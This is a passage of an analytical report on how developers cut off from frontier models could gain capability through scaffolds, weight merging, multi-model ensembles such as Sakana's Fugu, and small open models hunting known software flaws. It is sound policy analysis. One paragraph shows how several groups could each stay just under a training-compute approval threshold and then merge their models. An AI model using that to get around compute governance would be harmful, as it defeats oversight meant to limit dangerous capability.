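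Yao and colleagues also tested how much a developer gains on this kind of work by matching scaffolds to models. They chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and measured the gain on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of completely correct results by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and hardly changed the average score. More expensive scaffolds weren't reliably better. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one scaffold cost almost three times as much as another and completed fewer tasks correctly.

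Starace's results are the main evidence that scaffolds can do more without automatic feedback, since his agents could not check their answers against the official ones. One of his scaffolds has a separate rater that reviews progress and can send the work back. On the harder questions, this scaffold beat ReAct with the Claude models but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. He did not test an open model, which an excluded developer could download, so it isn't clear whether such a model would judge its own work well enough to benefit.

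## Experiments with merging the weights of open models

Unlike scaffolds and repeated sampling, model merging produces new weights, but it requires no training. Many developers have published fine-tuned versions of open models on the website Hugging Face. If merging could reliably combine the strengths of these models, an excluded developer could use other people's training to build a better model at almost no cost.

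### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually destroys what both had learned. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of only 10 units has 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and a language model's layers have thousands of units. If two networks started from different random weights, the unit that responds to numbers may be in position 7 in one and position 301 in the other. Averaging position by position then blends unrelated units.

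Fine-tuned copies of one base model avoid this problem because they inherit its ordering. The unit in position 7 still does much the same job in every copy, so a developer can meaningfully add or average the changes. Fine-tuning also tends to move the weights only a short way. Song and Zheng give a bound on the harm that averaging two models can do:

loss of the averaged model − average loss of the two models ≤ (s / 8) × d²

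Loss measures how badly a model predicts, d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and s is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. If the models are twice as far apart, merging them could do up to four times as much harm. The bound limits this harm but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

An excluded developer can therefore merge two descendants of DeepSeek-V3, but can't simply average Kimi K2.5 with gpt-oss-120b, because the two models differ in size, design and ancestry. An ensemble could still use both, because it combines outputs. Researchers can match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging them, but Song and Zheng report that the matched networks can still process information on incompatible scales.

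### Task vectors and conflicting changes

Most merging methods start from the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the base model and θᵢ is one of its fine-tuned versions. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors of n models to the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The developer chooses the scaling factor λ. Setting it to 1/n gives the plain average of the n fine-tuned models. Subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour.

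Suppose that a base model has only four weights, and that one developer has fine-tuned it on mathematics and another on code:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics model | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Code model | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Code task vector | 0 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
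| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Plain average, λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.25 | −1.05 | 0.6 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.5 |

With λ = 1, the merged model includes the full mathematics change to weight 1 and the full code change to weight 2. The two changes to weight 3 have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the merged weight matches neither the value from mathematics training nor the value from code training.

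TIES tries to resolve such conflicts. It first discards the smallest changes in each task vector, which removes both changes to weight 4. For each remaining weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and drops any change that goes the other way. On weight 3, it keeps the mathematics model's −0.3 and drops the code model's +0.2. Finally, it averages the changes that are left. A related method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Model Stock averages the fine-tuned models and moves the result back towards the base, going further if the task vectors point in very different directions.

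Evolutionary search varies the merging recipes that score best, much as Imbue's scaffold does with programs. A recipe is a short list of numbers, such as the share of each parent model to use in each part of the network, and the software scores it by building and testing the merged model. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) use 14 numbers per recipe in *Darwin Family*. One of them sets how much weight to give a separate measurement of which parts of each parent matter most for reasoning.

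### Merging whatever is available

Many successful merges combine models with separate specialities. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested a mix of models closer to what an excluded developer would find online. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and downloaded 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The set for Llama 3.2 3B included models for mathematics and coding, and one called Shark-Tank-Offer-Evaluator. From each set, they merged random subsets of 2 to 10 models, as well as all 12, using six methods, and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

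| Base model | Accuracy of base | Accuracy of best fine-tuned version | All 12 merged by task arithmetic, compared with base | Compared with best fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3% | 50.4% | +0.9 points | +0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 59.0% | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 54.5% | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 58.1% | +0.7 | +1.5 |

In three of the four families, merges of four or more models by task arithmetic scored higher on average than the best single fine-tuned version. But those fine-tuned versions were easy to beat. For both Qwen models, the best one did worse than the base, and for Llama 3.2 3B it was only 0.1 points better. Only Llama 3.1 8B had a fine-tuned version that clearly improved on the base, and no merge of four or more models matched it. A developer who tested all 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the best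 would have done better than one who merged them.

Still, every task-arithmetic merge of six or more fine-tuned models beat the base, although only a quarter of the individual models did. The individual models must have contained some useful changes that averaging brought out. But merging all 12 added an average of only 1.0 points, while tools added 20 points to K2.5's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

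The more elaborate methods did worse. With all 12 models, TIES and Model Stock both averaged 0.13 points above the base, partly because they hardly changed the weights. Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for TIES and to 1 for task arithmetic, and Model Stock keeps the merged weights closer to the base whenever the models disagree. Two newer methods that rework the main directions of the task vectors, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, moved the weights much further and lost 2.4 and 5.4 points. Iso-C also produced the largest gain on any single benchmark, 13% on a test of physical reasoning with Llama 3.2 3B, so the average hides some big changes in both directions.

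Merging worked more smoothly when the models had different specialties. Hitit and colleagues combined mathematics and medical models, and the result did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone. An excluded developer could therefore get one model that handles both fields about as well as two separate ones. The benchmarks mostly have short answers and the models are small, so the study doesn't show how merging affects long reasoning or tool use.

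### How much more models can add

The gains in that study were still growing slowly as Hitit and colleagues merged more models, which raises the possibility that a developer could keep improving a model by merging hundreds. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the returns diminish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine fields: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code. They then built 10,866 merged models with four methods and measured the loss on text from those fields. The average results fit the formula

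loss = L* + B / N^β + (A / N^γ) / (k + b)

where N is the number of parameters in the base model and k is the number of models merged. The other letters are constants that Wang and colleagues fitted to the data.

Only the last term depends on k, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. Merging therefore cannot bring the loss below the sum of the first two terms, L* and B / N^β. L* would remain even for an enormous base model, and B / N^β falls only as the base gets larger. When all nine models were merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest base and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion parameters.

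The last term shrinks in this way because each task vector combines a change shared by all the models with deviations specific to one model. Averaging k task vectors preserves the shared change, but the variance of the deviations falls in proportion to 1/k, and so does the extra loss they cause. Merging an unlimited number of models would therefore give the base model plus the shared change.

Merging more models brings diminishing returns. Merging six models gave about 90% of the improvement that merging all nine gave. Wang and colleagues describe b as small. If it is between 0 and 1, merging nine models provides 80% to 89% of the improvement over a single model that merging an unlimited number would provide. Benchmark scores levelled off even sooner than the loss. On two Llama models, most of the gain came from merging the first three models.

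Wang and colleagues gave every fine-tuned model the same kind of training, and they acknowledge that better fine-tuning could lower the floor. But that would itself require training, as would a larger base model. The formula describes averages over many merges of ordinary fine-tuned models, so an unusually good combination is still possible.

### TNG's Chimera models

The best-known attempt at such a combination came from TNG, a German software consultancy, which merged two of the strongest open models of early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and V3-0324. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3 and have 671 billion parameters in the same layout, but V3-0324 answers more directly than R1 and uses fewer tokens.

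*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) first tried a series of weighted averages. All of them worked, which supports the idea that models with a common ancestor stay compatible. Scores rose gradually as the share of R1 increased, but the style of the answers changed suddenly. Models with less than about 50.4% R1 generally didn't produce the marker that ends R1's reasoning, while models with more usually did. Answer length also rose steeply near an equal mix.

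According to TNG's *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera*, these results led to a simpler recipe for R1T, the model TNG released in April 2025. In most layers of the DeepSeek models, a small network called a router sends each token to 8 of 256 groups of weights, known as routed experts. R1T copies all its routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the routers, from V3-0324, without averaging any weights. TNG (2025) reports that building the model took less than an hour of CPU time.

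Klagges and colleagues concluded that R1T was about as intelligent as R1 while using about 40% fewer output tokens. They judged intelligence mainly by AIME 2024 and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. R1T looked weaker when TNG later adopted harder tests. It was 5 points behind R1 on AIME 2024 and 12 behind on AIME 2025, though level with it on GPQA Diamond.

In July 2025, TNG released a successor, R1T2, which also includes weights from R1-0528, DeepSeek's newer and stronger version of R1. The table gives scores from TNG's model card, *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera*, as re-uploaded by TVS759.

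| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot, a programming test | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

R1T2 beat R1 on three of the four tests and tied on the other, but scored below R1-0528 on all four. TNG (2025) describes it as "not quite" on the level of R1-0528, which understates a gap of 17.5 points on AIME 2025. TNG measured R1T and R1T2 itself but mostly used published scores for the parents, so differences of a point or two mean little.

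R1T2's main advantage is that it takes less compute to run. TNG estimates that it is about 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528, largely because its answers are shorter. An excluded developer who relies on repeated sampling could make about two attempts with R1T2 for each one with R1-0528, though the extra attempts wouldn't help with problems that only R1-0528 can solve.

Some outside evidence supports the claim about efficiency. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a tool in which language models write machine-checked proofs. Its developers switched from R1 to R1T2 for faster responses, although they considered R1T2 arguably less advanced at pure reasoning. Successful proofs took an average of 1.06 calls to R1T2 and 1.31 to R1. These averages exclude failed proofs, so they don't show which model could prove more.

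Merging may not be the best way to shorten answers. Klagges and colleagues cite an experiment by Moonshot's Kimi Team in which fine-tuning a model with a penalty for long answers saved more tokens than merging did. Merging is still attractive for a developer with no spare chips, because fine-tuning a 671-billion-parameter model takes a lot of hardware.

### Claims for merges in 2026

R1-0528 was also an open model, so R1T2 made good performance cheaper without raising the best performance available from open models. Kim and colleagues at the South Korean company VIDRAFT make a stronger claim for evolutionary merging. They merged Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with a version that another developer had fine-tuned on reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They report that the merged model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85.5% for the original Qwen model.

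FINAL-Bench's model card, *Darwin-27B-Opus*, describes how VIDRAFT got this score. The merged model answered all 198 questions once and got 148 right, or 74.7%. VIDRAFT then gave it eight more attempts at each of the 50 it got wrong. Taking a majority vote, with a further check when the vote was close, corrected 24 answers.

Choosing which questions to retry requires the answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. The procedure also can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so it could only raise the score. The card gives no score for the original Qwen model under the same procedure. Even if the two scores were comparable, a gap of 1.4 points amounts to fewer than three questions. Kim and colleagues write that they averaged their results over several runs with identical settings for every model, which is hard to reconcile with the card.

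The average across nine benchmarks also rose only modestly, from about 76.7% for the original model to 78.6%, with a stated uncertainty of 4 points. A search that tries many merging recipes and keeps the highest-scoring one will also tend to pick recipes that scored well by chance.

On the card's April 2026 leaderboard, the merged model ranked below two open models, Kimi K2.5 at 87.6% and Qwen3.5-397B at 88.4%. The card lists 90% for another merge, without details. VIDRAFT's *Darwin-28B-Opus* reports 88.9% for a later merge, and its *Darwin-36B-Opus* reports 88.4% for another. All these scores for merged models come from the developer, and the 88.9% came from a "3-stage adaptive evaluation". No independent test appears to have ranked a 2026 merge above the best open model available at the time.

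### Recombining and creating capability

In each of these cases, the capability came from earlier training. TNG rearranged capabilities that DeepSeek had trained into R1 and R1-0528. VIDRAFT's merge drew on reasoning from a closed frontier model. Even the fine-tuned models in the scaling-law experiments learned from solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1.

Merged models sometimes beat all their parents. Klagges and colleagues cite a TIES merge of DeepSeek's mathematics and coding models that outperformed both on reasoning benchmarks. According to its model card, R1T2 had a hallucination rate of 5.5%, compared with 7.7% for the best of its parents. A merged model could beat its parents if they make different mistakes or if some problems need skills from more than one of them. But none of these examples is a jump to a new level of capability.

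It seems more common for a merged model to score between its parents. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics and coding versions. The merged models mostly scored between their two parents, but generally did worse than both on hard mathematics problems. As in the study of public fine-tuned models, simple methods worked better than TIES.

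Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers to extract information about language, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, from each model's last layer. The merged models often contained more of this information than either parent, particularly about the structure of words and sentences. However, the amount of information was only weakly related to benchmark performance, and knowing grammar is very different from being able to solve harder problems. The results therefore give little reason to expect that merging creates hidden abilities that a better prompt or scaffold could bring out.

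An excluded developer might gain more by using merging to pool training. Wang and colleagues found that merging separately fine-tuned models works nearly as well as fine-tuning one model on all the data. Nine groups could each fine-tune K2.5 with just under the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires approval, then merge the results. This would combine almost 9 × 10^22 FLOP of training without approval, unless the rules counted the nine runs as one. That is only about 3% of the compute Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. Recruiting hundreds of groups would not make up the difference, because most of the benefit of merging comes from the first five or six models.

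## Reported results from systems that combine several models

An excluded developer can use an ensemble to combine models that are too different to merge, such as Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Some companies now sell such systems. The best known is Fugu, which Sakana AI launched in June 2026, claiming that it matched two of Anthropic's strongest models.

### Ways to combine models

In routing, a small program or model reads each request and sends it to the model most likely to handle it well. This uses little more compute than one ordinary answer. On a single-step question, though, the result can't be better than the best answer the models would have given individually.

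Voting takes the most common answer, as with repeated samples from one model, but here the answers come from several different models.

In layered synthesis, several models write drafts, and another model reads them all and writes a new answer. Unlike voting, this works for long answers such as programs and proofs. The model writing the new answer can combine the good parts of drafts that are each partly wrong, but it can also discard a correct draft.

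In learned coordination, the developer trains a model to coordinate the others. For each request, this coordinator selects which models to use and, in some systems, what prompt to send each one and which earlier answers to include.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that three models are each right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two are:

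0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If fifteen models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 95% of the time. But if they always fail on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time however many models vote.

When models differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even if their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the 90% model alone.

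These calculations assume that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. When a question has many possible wrong answers, the wrong votes may split, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. The accuracy of voting therefore depends heavily on how often models choose the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. All 37 were wrong on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied across the 160 questions, spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, so it averaged about 60%.

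A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), covered 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. Pairs of models often agreed when both were wrong, especially if they shared characteristics such as a common origin. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of theirs, although neither company has publicly stated a connection. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so voting may become less useful as models improve.

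*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the most recent measurement. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but weak models in the pool could also have lowered the vote's accuracy, as in the example with one strong model and two weaker ones.

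At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if a question has four options, the chance that at least one of 15 random guessers picks the right one is 98.7%.

### From fixed mixtures to trained coordinators

Mixture-of-Agents, a method from 2024, popularized layered synthesis. In each layer, several models read the answers from the previous layer and write new ones, and a fixed model writes the final answer. In 2025, other researchers found that repeated samples from the best single model could beat such a mixture, presumably because weaker models contribute worse drafts.

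Later results fit that explanation. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mixture-of-Agents with seven worker models scored 39% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. GPT-5, one of the seven, scored 59.5% when it did all the work in the paper's own system.

Sakana AI, where most of the Trinity team works, also developed a search method in 2025 that can assign each new attempt at a problem to any of several models. The company then trained two kinds of coordinator, and Fugu builds on both.

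Trinity's coordinator has only 0.6 billion parameters. A small added layer reads the coordinator's hidden state, the list of numbers it uses internally to represent the conversation so far, and chooses a model and one of three roles for it. The system discards any text the coordinator writes. A thinker plans, a worker carries out the next step, and a verifier accepts the solution or asks for changes. The process ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns. Xu and colleagues adjusted fewer than 20,000 of the coordinator's parameters, using an evolutionary search that tests random variations and averages the best.

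The other coordinator writes its plan in words. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce plans of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the worker that should follow it, and a list of the earlier answers that worker may read. For a programming problem, the plan might have one worker devise an algorithm and another write the code.

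Nielsen and colleagues trained their coordinator with reinforcement learning on 960 problems. A plan earned 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. Training took 200 rounds of 256 plans. Even if each plan had been 10,000 tokens long, training on them would have taken about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require approval. This estimate excludes the inference needed for the workers' answers. A limit on training would therefore do little to stop an excluded developer from building a coordinator.

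The Conductor and Trinity both used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside smaller open models. The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. Its lead was much larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited how much the workers could write. On AIME 2025, it beat the best worker by 20 points with the limit and by 2.5 points without it. A plan with several steps gets several times the token allowance of a single answer, so some of the larger lead probably comes from having more room to reason. Xu and colleagues checked for this by giving single models five times as many tokens, and report that Trinity still did better.

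### How Sakana built Fugu

Sakana AI, which has not trained a frontier model of its own, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*. Export controls had recently restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company presented Fugu as protection against such restrictions. If one provider withdrew its models, Fugu's coordinator could send the work to another.

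Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) names three of the workers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three are closed frontier models. Fugu's launch results therefore show what a company can achieve with access to models that others trained at great expense, but they provide little evidence of what an excluded developer could achieve with only open models.

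The basic version of Fugu drops Trinity's roles and picks one worker for each input. Sakana AI trained it as follows:

1. It ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers, and recorded each worker's average score on each question.
2. It converted the scores for each question into target probabilities, using p(j) = exp(rⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ/τ). Here rⱼ is the average score of worker j, and the constant τ sets how strongly the target favours the best worker. With τ = 0.2, two workers that score 0.9 and 0.5 get probabilities of 88% and 12%.
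3. It trained the coordinator to match these probabilities.
4. It refined the coordinator with an evolutionary search on complete coding tasks, where only a finished task counted as a success.

The last step was useful because some models reason well but handle tools badly, which single questions don't reveal.

Fugu-Ultra, the slower and stronger version, writes plans like the Conductor's. Each worker sees the others' work only where the plan allows it. Without this restriction, the later workers all tended to follow the first worker's approach.

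Synthesis can produce a correct answer when all the models' answers are wrong, which voting can't do. In one example from the technical report, Gemini and GPT-5.5 both wrongly answered a Humanity's Last Exam question about the outcome of a situation in a computer game. Gemini used a wrong defence statistic and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. A second run of Gemini read both attempts, kept the correct parts of each and reached the right answer. Sakana AI selected this example, so it doesn't show how often synthesis corrects such errors.

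### Fugu's scores

The table compares Fugu-Ultra with the best of the three named workers on each benchmark.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Best worker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, software repair | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | +2.4 |
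| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 |
| CharXiv, questions about charts | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking, customer service | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 0 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | −1.0 |
| MRCR v2, finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 |

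Fugu-Ultra beat all three workers on seven of the eleven tests, with the largest gains in programming. Basic Fugu was less reliable, scoring 59.0 on SWE-bench Pro, ten points below Opus 4.8 alone.

Sakana AI tested Fugu itself but took most of the worker models' scores from their makers or from public leaderboards, so differences in scaffolds and settings could shift the comparison by a few points in either direction. The SWE-bench Pro result is particularly uncertain because an audit has since found many broken tasks in that benchmark.

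The claim that Fugu matches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview has the same weakness. Sakana AI had no access to either model, so it compared Fugu with scores that Anthropic and others had published. Where both models had a score, it used the higher one, which set a harder test for Fugu. But Fugu still had the advantage of combining several models while being compared with a single one.

### Where the gain comes from

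Some of the advantage of these systems comes from using different models for different kinds of work. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much. The middle column below shows the average score from choosing the best single model for each benchmark and using it for every question in that benchmark.

| System | Best single model overall | Best model for each test | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
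| Trinity, 4 tests | 66.0 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Conductor, 7 tests | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| Fugu-Ultra, 11 tests | 70.5 | 72.8 | 74.4 |

For Trinity, the single models worked within its system of roles. Choosing a model for each test accounts for 40% to 70% of the total gain. The rest, which includes any benefit from the models working together, is about 1.5 points in each system. The comparison slightly favours the middle column because the models in that column were chosen using the test results. Even so, a developer could get much of the benefit from a short list of which model is best at each kind of task.

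Trinity's coordinator may work partly like such a list. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the coordinator's hidden state to identify without error which of the four benchmarks a question came from.

Most of Fugu's improvement over time also comes from better workers. In an earlier beta announcement, also titled *Sakana Fugu*, Fugu-Ultra scored 54.2 on SWE-bench Pro and its best worker, Opus 4.6, scored 53.4. By June, Fugu-Ultra's score had risen by 19.5 points and the best available worker's score by 15.8. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports further gains of up to 7.9 points after the company added the latest frontier models.

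Other systems that combine models have had equally short leads. The developer Johan Land reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 with a system that used several models, and a single model passed that score within days.

### What outside users found

No controlled independent test of Fugu appears to exist. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected early impressions, which were less favourable than the benchmarks. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow", as his usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and judged its results worse than Fable's in practice. Another user wrote that a game Fugu programmed was notably worse than GPT-5.5's version and needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it would run.

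Developers were more positive about code review, where they rated Fugu about level with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In one comparison on a small game, Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, although the tester preferred the output from Opus. These reports come from individual users who each tried only a few tasks, but they still count against the idea that Fugu could replace Fable 5 in everyday use.

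Sakana AI's own longer experiments are also less decisive than it suggests. In one, agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, with three runs per system. Fugu-Ultra had an average error of 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In another, the systems wrote programs to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776, well above the best single model's 0.642, but basic Fugu scored well below both, at 0.473.

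### Teams of open models

The best controlled evidence on what an excluded developer could achieve comes from the Conductor. Nielsen and colleagues trained it further on random subsets of its worker models, then tested it with only the open models, which had 27 to 32 billion parameters each. When the workers' output was limited, this system beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%.

This is a substantial improvement for such small models, but Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three closed workers and could use its allowance on only one answer. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that the open team beat GPT-5 or Gemini. But they did not use the strongest open models of the time, so a better team was possible.

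When closed models were available, the coordinators made little use of the open ones. Trinity's coordinator stopped choosing them on LiveCodeBench, and the original Conductor used them only in very specific situations. Open models may therefore add little to a frontier team but still help each other, especially if they are similar in strength and make different mistakes. The Nemotron versions used in the mathematical olympiad are an example, since one solved practice problems that the other missed.

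Later versions of Fugu make greater use of open models. Sakana AI announced a partnership with NVIDIA to add the open Nemotron models to the pool. The Decoder reports that the two companies want to show that open models can hold their own against the frontier if something coordinates them well. Sakana says on its product page, *Sakana Fugu*, that version 2.0 of Fugu-Ultra uses "open and specialized models" and does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models. The company reports that this version has the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which is the company's own internal test.

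Sakana AI states that Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are not in this version's pool, but it doesn't list the models that are, and it keeps the routing secret. Its description of the pool doesn't rule out closed models, because a specialised model can be closed and a pool that does not rely on any individual frontier model may still contain several. If this version used only open models, it would be the strongest evidence so far that an excluded developer could get close to the frontier by combining them.

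Fugu Max, a cheaper version, draws on the largest pool of models, many of them open. Sakana AI reports that it had the best score on six benchmarks among models in a similar price range. This comparison measures value for money, and it too does not show whether closed models contributed to the scores.

Users can't change the pools of models in Fugu-Ultra or Fugu Max. Basic Fugu lets them exclude particular models, so an outside tester could exclude its closed models and measure how far the scores fall. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

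## Small open models and restricted frontier models compared on security work

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Only members of a consortium, Project Glasswing, could use it, so that they could repair important software first. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* puts the consortium at eleven organisations and cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was delaying wider access until it had enough compute to serve more customers.

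Anthropic published several of the flaws Mythos had found, after the software's maintainers fixed them. People without access to Mythos then tried to find the same flaws with models they could get, including open models that run on a single graphics card. Much like excluded developers, they had finished models and their own scaffolds but couldn't use the frontier model. Their results are only roughly comparable with those from Mythos, because they knew that a flaw existed and usually knew which file it was in.

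### Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the code that contained two of these flaws and asked eight models, mostly small and open, to look for security problems in it. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws. Each model got a single request without tools, and the prompts included some background and often a hint about what to consider.

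All eight models found Anthropic's main showcase, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Results were uneven on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and on harmless code that looks dangerous. The table shows the open models.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired FreeBSD code safe | Found the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | Yes | No |
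| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | Partly | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | No | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | No | In 3 of 4 runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | No | No |

Many larger closed models also failed on the harmless code, which Fort presents as a sign that skill in security doesn't rise smoothly with size or price. But he first ran that test in May 2025, and newer Claude models pass it.

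Fort added the runs on repaired code after a reader noticed that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw there. Including a further model that the table leaves out, the models raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs. By the selection formula for verifiers, a warning from such models means very little. Suppose that one function in a thousand has a flaw of this kind, and that the models flag every flawed function and 68% of the sound ones:

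0.001 / (0.001 + 0.68 × 0.999) ≈ 0.15%

About one warning in 700 would be correct, hardly better than picking functions at random. The true rate is probably higher, because repaired code looks almost the same as the flawed version and is harder to recognize as safe than ordinary code.

Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He means the software and expertise that choose what the model looks at and filter what it reports. AISLE's business is building such a system, so it gains if customers believe this. Fort acknowledges that the models were given the relevant code, so their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to similar pieces of code on its own.

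Others cited the study less carefully. The Decoder wrote that tests by AISLE and Vidoc Security suggested that small, openly available models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had displayed, although only one of AISLE's eight models fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw and Vidoc had used closed frontier models. In *Mythos*, Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, criticises such claims more generally, arguing that finding a known flaw again means little unless the tester also reports the false-alarm rate and shows that the technique works elsewhere.

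### Finding a flaw in a large codebase

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep tested how much the isolated code had helped. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, then only the relevant function, and ran every test eight times. Three of the models were closed (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Semgrep counts the other two, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.6-Plus, as open.

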